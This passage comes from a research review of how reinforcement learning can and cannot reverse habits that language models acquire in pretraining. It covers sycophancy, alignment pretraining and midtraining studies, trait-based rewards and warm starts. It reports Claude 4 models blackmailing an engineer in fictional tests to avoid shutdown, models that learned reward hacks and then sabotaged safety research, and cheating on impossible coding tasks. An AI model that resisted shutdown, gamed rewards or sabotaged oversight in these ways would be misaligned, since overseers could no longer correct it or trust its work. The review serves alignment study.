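| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three pretrained models already agreed with the user about 72% of the time, and supervised finetuning made them agree more often. OLMo 3 became another 12 percentage points more sycophantic during its final training stage. There is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would make a model agree with users more, so the increase may be a side effect, but the study did not isolate the cause.

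Training affected other kinds of sycophancy differently. On a test in which a simulated user argues against a correct answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, all three released models gave way less often than their pretrained versions. Tülu 3's rate, for example, fell from 59.0% to 45.7%. On a test of flattery and excessive validation in personal advice, all three became much more sycophantic, mostly during supervised finetuning.

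Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why such rates can mislead. They measured how strongly a model prefers its own answer and how far a user's claim shifts that preference, both as differences between logits. If a wrong claim shifts the preference by 3, a model that prefers the correct answer by 2 will switch, but one that prefers it by 6 will not, although the claim influenced both equally. In the 13 models they tested, training after pretraining made these preferences roughly two to twenty times larger. The released models therefore switched less often when a question included a wrong claim, even though the claims shifted their preferences at least as much.

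In conversation, the released models were more sycophantic than the pretrained ones. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept the answer. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they were least confident in. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining and to give in to objections during later training.

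The rate also differs a good deal between models. On the philosophy questions from the 2022 test, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found 59.7% for Google's chat model Gemma 2 27B and 84% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B.

At rates like these, the habit of agreeing with users probably doesn't persist for lack of samples that disagree. If a pretrained model disagreed with the user 28% of the time on every prompt, 99.5% of groups of 16 responses would contain a disagreement. At 6.5%, the rate for the released OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, about two-thirds would. These rates are averages, and a model may always agree on some prompts, but a developer who rewarded independent answers should still find plenty to reinforce.

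A more likely explanation is that human feedback has often rewarded agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when users complained that an update had made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, obsequious. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models that limited sycophancy. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days, so it did not have to train the sycophancy away.

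The persistence of sycophancy is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't reverse a pretrained habit, because developers mostly weren't rewarding the opposite behaviour.

### Two studies of training on text about AI

Pretraining data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model that learns to predict such behaviour from AIs might behave the same way when acting as an AI assistant. Two studies tested this idea using some of the same documents and reached different conclusions about how much the effect matters.

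Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. For each of 2,671 of these scenarios, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and stories, about an AI in a similar situation. These documents made up about 1% of the training data in two of the models.

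The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same supervised finetuning and DPO, which included safety examples. When a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) was used to instruct the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This 25-point gap was still large, though down from 36 points before the finetuning and DPO. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned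 action less often than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models imitate their training documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested midtraining on documents about AI, using a model similar in size to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Midtraining comes between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. At this stage, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set. All three then had supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

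On the scenarios from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. Outside those scenarios, the content of the documents made little consistent difference. In chat tests, which covered topics including deception and dangerous advice, the model trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI mostly scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents, possibly because training on any documents about the subject made it more salient. In agentic tests, where a model takes actions instead of just answering, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

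| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Extra documents | About 5.5 billion tokens in the main runs | About 340 million tokens |
| When the model read them | Throughout pretraining, or only near the end | After pretraining |
| Later training | Supervised finetuning and DPO, with safety examples | Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks |
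| Tests | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, chat and agentic tasks |

The two studies agree where they overlap. Both found that the documents affected answers to the scenarios, and in OpenAI's model some of that effect survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that the effect hardly spread to less similar tests, which Tice and colleagues had not run. OpenAI's models made far fewer misaligned choices in the scenarios to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

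The comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning caused the smaller effect, because the studies also differed in amount of text, timing and model size. On nearly all the chat tests, OpenAI's models improved during reinforcement learning whichever documents they had read, even though the reward did not cover safety. Reinforcement learning therefore mattered more than the documents on those tests, but it did not necessarily erase their effect.

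Timing is an uncertain explanation. Tice and colleagues found only a small difference after all training, with misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when documents were added throughout and 15.2% when they were added at the very end. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger difference when they inserted first-person reflections on values into pretraining documents. Models that saw these reflections from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that saw them only near the end, and the advantage grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points when the researchers used a larger model and more data. Neither study included reinforcement learning.

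Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the training method more directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models choose which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. In the final training examples, both motives lead to the same choice, so only the midtraining documents favour one over the other. When the motives conflicted, documents about the charter raised the share of choices that followed it by 34 percentage points after supervised finetuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the profitable ship.

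Supervised finetuning can also override the documents if it contradicts them. Another model, given 190 million tokens of midtraining, followed the charter in 90% of its choices. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 finetuning examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

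What the reinforcement learning rewards may also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. Models trained on such documents kept their advantage throughout later reinforcement learning. That stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's stage rewarded success on reasoning tasks.

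### Rewarding good conduct directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far a correction spreads when the reward targets general traits. They had a language model write difficult but realistic conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering.

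Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it is real. A good response withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and carefully summarises the evidence. Such criteria can distinguish a slightly better response from a slightly worse one, which helps rewards vary even if no response is perfect.

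These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run. The resulting model scored 0.607 on held-out conversations about the traits, compared with 0.406 for a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. It also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and usefulness, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

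The researchers then trained a model using only conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. In one of these tests, the model faced impossible programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so training on health conversations had reduced cheating in code, although cheating remained a large problem.

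A control experiment shows that the improvement came from the reward, not just from training on the same prompts. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked.

The model also refused almost twice as often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. This doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

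The correction also held up fairly well when the model was prompted or finetuned to give bad medical advice. The prompt lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests by 0.251 and the new model's by 0.119. After the finetuning, the new model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. This smaller drop may therefore be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the rewarded traits.

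This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can shift behaviour across many situations at once. It is weaker evidence about very rare behaviour, because the ordinary model already scored moderately on the trait conversations. Similarly, the puzzle models learned to switch tools only when successes were common enough.

### Safety training that covered chat but not agents

Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave models documents about reward hacks and then trained them on tasks with exploitable rewards. The models reliably learned to hack. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. The documents presumably made hacks likely enough to appear in the models' samples, and the reward then reinforced them.

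Training a model on conversations may not correct its unwanted behaviour as an agent. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved acceptably in most chats, but in fictional scenarios where they could use tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues report that the great majority of the safety training at the time was ordinary chats without tools.

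The developers considered whether the safety training itself, or some other part of training, had encouraged the blackmail. They concluded that it happened mainly because the safety training did not cover such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in a dramatic story. In one scenario, misbehaviour was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to that character. Policy selection, where rewards under one label leave behaviour under another uncorrected, would produce a similar pattern.

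Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct the misbehaviour by training on scenarios like those in the test. They mostly used supervised finetuning, though they say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

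A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well even though it looked quite different from the test. The model trained on these examples also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained partly on scenarios similar to the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, which made it harder to see that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such scenarios.

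More varied reinforcement learning also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to their existing chat prompts. The tools were useless for the user's request, and the model never had to act on its own, but misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios still fell somewhat faster during training than it did with the plain chats.

Correcting agents' behaviour in the known scenarios left open how they would behave in others. In a follow-up, Anthropic simulated a wide range of other deployments and again found concerning behaviour.

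### A habit that reinforcement learning created

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning gave the company's models an unwanted habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

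The investigation led to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were almost 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared responses that contained creature words with responses to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

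The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but it also unintentionally reinforced mentions of goblins, much as traits correlated with quality became more common in the trait hitchhiking experiment. A goblin could appear in a response on almost any subject, so even if the word was rare at first, there would have been many chances to reinforce it during a large training run.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked it during training and found that mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them. The company also found many creature words in the supervised finetuning data for GPT-5.5, some of which came from earlier models' responses. Rewarded responses could thus become training examples for the next model, making it more likely to produce the same words.

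OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so these changes came too late for it. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

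OpenAI changed the developer prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, to tell the model not to mention goblins. This suppressed the habit without retraining, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction. It has not reported whether removing the reward and filtering the data prevented the habit in later models. Still, OpenAI was able to trace the habit largely to one reward and stop using that reward, which is rarely possible for a habit that comes from pretraining.

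## What makes reversal easier?

The best-supported way to make a reversal easier is a warm start, a short phase of supervised finetuning that makes the wanted behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to reward. Developers can also change how they sample responses or what they optimise, but most of these methods still need the model to succeed occasionally. Better pretraining data can stop a habit from forming, but this is expensive and doesn't help a model that has already been trained.

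### A short warm start

Razin and colleagues tried four remedies on NarrativeQA, the question-answering dataset on which reinforcement learning had made no progress. The table gives the average reward on the training prompts.

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Sampling temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
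| Entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

Raising the temperature above 1 gives rare tokens more probability, but a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and most of the extra probability goes to tokens that make the response worse. An entropy bonus has the same weakness. Temperature would help more if there were only two possible answers. It divides every logit before the softmax, so a temperature of 2 would halve the logit gap and raise the wanted answer from 0.1% to about 3%.

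A warm start with 40% of the usual finetuning steps and 1% of the labelled examples was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after a full warm start. That reward, about 0.52, is slightly higher than the 0.493 that supervised finetuning alone reached with all the examples. The small warm start also considerably reduced the number of prompts with a low reward spread, as expected if the warm start works by restoring the gradient.

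The two-answer model shows why a little supervised finetuning is enough. Finetuning takes about 2 units of time to raise the probability of the wanted answer from 0.1% to 5%. Reinforcement learning then takes about 12 units to raise it to 50%, instead of 506 without the warm start.

A warm start with supervised finetuning addresses both the weak gradient and the shortage of successes. However, someone has to write the examples, and supervised finetuning can damage the model's other skills more than reinforcement learning does, so there is good reason to keep the warm start short.

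### When supervised finetuning goes on too long

A long warm start can also leave the model with too little variety. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems. They saved copies after one to almost six passes through the data, then trained each copy with GRPO for 400 steps. The last column shows each copy's highest chance during GRPO of solving a problem within ten attempts.

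| Passes through the examples | Entropy before GRPO | Success in one attempt before GRPO | Best result within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the copy with the highest accuracy, but here that copy was the worst choice. In a more thorough evaluation after training, the first and last copies scored much closer together, at 59.7% and 55.3%, and the copy with 1.9 passes did best at 64.3%. All five copies did worse on this evaluation after GRPO than before.

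The entropy in the table measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its response. It is the sum of −p ln p over all possible tokens, averaged over 40 prompts. Aphale and Liu suggest a cut-off of 0.18 and treat a copy below it as a risky starting point. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.6% and 4.4% has this entropy. As a second check, they compare entropy at steps 10 and 150 of GRPO and stop the run if it has fallen by more than half.

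The first check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any responses, but the cut-off is unreliable. Aphale and Liu chose it using the same Qwen runs, and it flags the copy with 1.9 passes even though that copy did best in the thorough evaluation. In one of the three repetitions, it also missed the copy with 3.8 passes. Ranking copies by entropy is more useful than looking at the exact value, since copies with lower entropy tended to do worse (a correlation of 0.69 over 15 runs).

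They attribute the poor results to the share of groups that give no training signal. With groups of 8, more than half give none once the success rate drops below 8.3%. In one run that started from the most heavily finetuned copy, the success rate fell to 2%, at which 85% of groups give none. This helps to explain why the model did not recover, but not why its success rate fell, because a group without a signal barely changes the weights.

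A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates of 35% to 41%, and longer finetuning did not visibly harm it. Longer finetuning therefore seems riskiest for a model that is still weak at the task.

Restoring entropy afterwards did not help the most heavily finetuned Qwen copy. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token. This raised the copy's success rate before GRPO to 60%, but its best result within ten attempts during GRPO was 21.4%. A KL penalty did not help either. They tested each remedy once, at one strength, so other versions might work.

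A warm start meant to reverse a behaviour should use varied examples, because one that teaches a single fixed sentence of disagreement may just replace the old habit with a new one.

### Rewarding unusual responses

A developer without written examples can try to get more out of sampling. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, give the model a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of the group. The method adds four steps to GRPO:

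1. For each response, average the model's internal state in its last layer over all the tokens, and compress the result into a vector h of 512 numbers.
2. Compute the matrix Σ = λI + (sum of hhᵀ over the group), where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. This matrix is large in directions that many of the responses share.
3. Give each response a bonus of hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which lies between 0 and 1 and is small if many other responses point the same way.
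4. Add β times the bonus to the ordinary reward, where β sets its strength.

Suppose 15 of 16 responses have the same vector and the 16th has a vector perpendicular to it. If all the vectors have length 1 and λ is 1, each of the 15 gets a bonus of 1/16 and the 16th gets 1/2. The rewards then differ even if every response fails, so the group produces an update.

That update favours unusual responses, whether or not they are closer to the wanted behaviour. If GRPO divides by the group's spread, the unusual response in this example has an advantage of about +3.9 no matter how small β is. A response must also appear in a group to receive a bonus. The method can therefore make rare kinds of response more common, but it can't be used to target a particular kind.

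Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. After ordinary GRPO, the model solved fewer problems than the original model when both had many attempts. With the bonus, it matched or beat the original. On a set of competition problems, the model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. Its responses were also less likely under the original model, whereas ordinary GRPO moved the model towards responses the original was already likely to give.

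The bonus can also reduce the number of responses someone has to score. In this version, the model writes many responses and the program selects a varied subset for scoring. For a model that generates protein sequences, the average number checked before finding a plausible one fell from 240 to about 7. The experiment used prediction software to judge plausibility, but in practice a laboratory would have to test each sequence.

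Selection helped strong models most and sometimes harmed weak ones. It also failed at a high temperature, probably because incoherent responses look unusual. All of these tests used tasks that can be solved in many ways. A model that habitually agrees with users might earn the bonus just by wording its agreement in a new way.

### Samples from prefixes and smaller models

Changing the text before the prompt can also change what a model samples. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and train a set of prefixes, which are sequences of vectors used in place of words. Each prefix starts out as a written instruction to use a particular reasoning strategy. Training rewards a prefix when the response is correct, and also when a classifier can tell from the response which prefix produced it. The second reward keeps the prefixes from all becoming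 the same.

This improved the chance of solving a problem within four attempts by up to 11.6% compared with standard methods. The original instructions helped even before training, mainly when the model had few attempts. A developer could therefore try a plain instruction first, such as asking the model to check the user's claim. But an instruction doesn't change the weights, so the habit remains whenever the instruction is absent. To reverse the habit without the instruction, the developer would still have to train the model on the responses it produced.

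The samples can also come from another model. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, noticed that small models give more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. They had a frozen small model write whole groups of responses early in training, and steadily reduced its share to zero by about halfway through. The larger model learned from both models' responses at first, then only from its own.

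An 8-billion-parameter model solved 23.8% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the early training samples, compared with 15.0% after ordinary GRPO. Filtering the small model's samples so that they were no more varied than the large model's lowered the score to 14.7%, so the variety seems to have caused the gain. Using only the small model's samples worked well at first, but performance later declined. Raising the temperature to 1.5 instead of using the small model also gave worse results late in training.

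With this method, sampling takes less compute, but the method helps reverse a strong habit only if the small model doesn't have the same habit. Models in the same family often learn from the same larger model, so they may well share habits.

Sampling from the small model may also leave the gradient small. If the algorithm corrects for the samples coming from a different model, it multiplies each response's update by the response's probability under the large model divided by its probability under the small one. A wanted answer with a probability of 0.1% under the large model and 10% under the small one would have its update scaled down to a hundredth. Successes would arrive more regularly, but the expected gradient from a given reward would be no larger. Without the correction, training is closer to supervised finetuning on the small model's successes.

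### Training on reward labels

A different objective can avoid the factor of p that makes policy gradients slow. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to reverse unwanted behaviour with rewards, used them to label responses and then trained the model on the labelled responses, much as in supervised finetuning.

In each round, the model writes a response to every training prompt, and a reward function scores it. The program adds the new responses to a pool, sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five equal parts, each with its own label. The model then learns to predict each response from the prompt and its label, with a KL penalty to limit how much the model changes. In the next round and after training, the prompt includes the label for the highest rewards.

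Suppose a wanted response has a probability of 0.1% and only that response earns a reward. All the successes fall in the top fifth, where they make up 0.5% of the responses. A model that learned this perfectly would produce the wanted response five times as often when given the top label. If each round used only new samples, four rounds would raise the rate from 0.1% to 62.5%. The real method is slower because the pool keeps old responses and the KL penalty limits how much the model changes. The method also needs some successes to start with, but 85,000 training prompts would produce about 85 in the first round.

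Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, sampling 25 continuations of each prompt. The method lowered the chance that at least one was toxic from 52.0% to 3.5%. PPO lowered it almost as much, to 4.4%.

Their sentiment test came closer to reversing a near-certain habit. On a set of negative prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 0.00% of the time before training, 46.6% after training with Quark, and 43.1% after training with PPO. GPT-2 already wrote positive text half the time after neutral prompts, so training probably had plenty of successes to reinforce there, and the change carried over to the negative prompts. The result therefore may not contradict the prediction that reversal should fail.

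Quark's design suppresses a behaviour without removing it. Quark keeps training the model to produce its worst responses when given the lowest label, so anyone who can supply that label can probably bring those responses back.

Other changes to the objective, such as the Delightful policy gradient, address different obstacles.

### Teaching a model to refuse

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combined a warm start with a reward both for refusing questions about a particular person, such as Stephen King, and for answering similar questions about others. The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, almost never refused questions about the chosen person at first, so without the warm start nearly every response to them would have earned the same poor reward.

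They began with supervised finetuning on written refusals, using about 6% of the available text about the person. They then used reinforcement learning on two kinds of question. For questions about the person, the model received half the reward for refusing and half for mentioning the person's name, which showed that it had identified the subject it was refusing to discuss. The other questions replaced the name with someone else's, such as J. K. Rowling's. For these, the model received half the reward for not refusing and half for staying close to its original answer.

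The table shows how well the model's answers matched the correct ones. After a successful reversal, the model scores low on questions about the person and high on questions about related subjects.

| Training | Questions about the person | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Warm start only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| GRPO with an instruction to forget the person | 44.2 | 65.5 |
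| Warm start, then GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| The same, without the similar questions about others | 19.9 | 23.6 |

This is good evidence for a warm start in an actual reversal. GRPO alone hardly changed the model and the warm start alone produced only part of the reversal, but together they had a large effect. An instruction during sampling could partly replace the warm start. It made refusals more common without any written examples, but it also did more damage to related answers.

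The last row shows why the training prompts matter as much as the starting probability. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the similar questions with unrelated ones, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to correct users' mistakes also needs prompts in which the user is right.

Even the best version lost about 14 points on related questions. The paper describes the method as unlearning, but it rewards the model for refusing, so the model may still know the answers.

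### Changing the data before reinforcement learning

A developer who trains a model from scratch can try to prevent habits that come from pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters, well before the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining*. In their best method, they used a classifier to judge each sentence in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. They trained the model on all the text, then prompted it with the "good" label.

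The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on most tests of language ability, though not on programming. Removing the bad text altogether also worked well, but it reduced ability more on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also compared this with learning a behaviour and then correcting it. Models pretrained normally on half or 90% of the data, with labels added only for the rest, ended up with worse scores than models that had seen labels from the start. On a test of leaking personal information, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts to do as badly as a finetuned model did after one.

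This supports prevention, but the models that received labels late also saw fewer of them, so the comparison does not separate timing from quantity. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised finetuning, and they gave no figures. Prevention was incomplete, since hostile prompts kept raising the scores of all their models.

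Geodesic Research made a related argument in 2026 that long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may reward misaligned behaviour and so create habits that are hard to remove later. The group therefore wants to prepare a model beforehand through midtraining and a warm start. The sampling obstacle would then help the developer by making the bad behaviour hard to learn.

How well this works is still an open question. Geodesic says that the field has not seriously tested how effective good preparation can be, and plans to put large open models through realistic reinforcement learning to find out. O'Brien, a Geodesic researcher, describes the results of one follow-up as modestly positive but not ready for production. Preparation also requires a developer to anticipate the bad behaviour, and the model may still discover it during a very long run.

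### Diagnosing a 99.9% habit

Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 99.9% of the time. The developer plans a run with 32,000 groups of 16 responses, but only 5% of the prompts, or 1,600, contain a mistake.

The developer should first estimate p, the probability of a correction. Sampling 10,000 responses to prompts with mistakes takes about 2% of the compute needed to sample for the full run and should produce about ten corrections. If it produces exactly ten, the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. The apparent corrections are worth reading, since some may contradict the user without finding the mistake. The developer can also use the sample to check whether the reward function scores hedging almost as highly as a correction, in which case the model may learn to hedge instead.

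At p = 0.001, about 25 of the 1,600 groups should contain a correction. The puzzle models needed about 35 for even odds, as the table shows, but that figure is only a rough guide for a large model.

| Starting probability | Expected successful groups | Budget needed for 35 | Sensible first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 238 | about a seventh of the plan | Run as planned |
| 0.001 | 25 | 1.4 times the plan | More prompts with mistakes, or a longer run |
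| 0.0001 | 2.6 | 14 times the plan | Warm start |
| 0.000001 | 0.03 | about 1,400 times the plan | Warm start, or new data if the model lacks the ability |

At 0.001, the remedy that takes the least compute is to change the mix of prompts. Raising the share of prompts with mistakes from 5% to 15% would give about 76 successful groups without more sampling. Based on the curve from the puzzle experiments, this would raise the chance of success from about 35% to 89%. Including some obvious mistakes may help further, because the model probably corrects those more often and the change may spread to less obvious ones.

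If p, the rate of corrections, is 0.0001, a warm start on written examples is likely to cost less than multiplying the computing budget by 14. Corrections need not become the usual response, since raising their rate to 1% would already give 238 successful groups. The developer should then estimate p again on prompts unlike the written examples, and check that the corrections vary and that the model still agrees with users who are right.

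If corrections are rarer still, the developer needs to know whether the model can make them. A simple test is to tell the model that the user's message may contain a mistake and ask it to find one. If it usually succeeds, it has the ability but rarely uses it without being told to. It can then write its own warm-start examples, which the developer checks and uses for training with the instruction removed.

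If the model can't find a mistake even when told to look for one, a few examples may teach it to sound critical without teaching it to recognise errors. It then needs more pretraining or midtraining data on the subject. The developer can repeat the test before starting reinforcement learning to see whether the new data helped.
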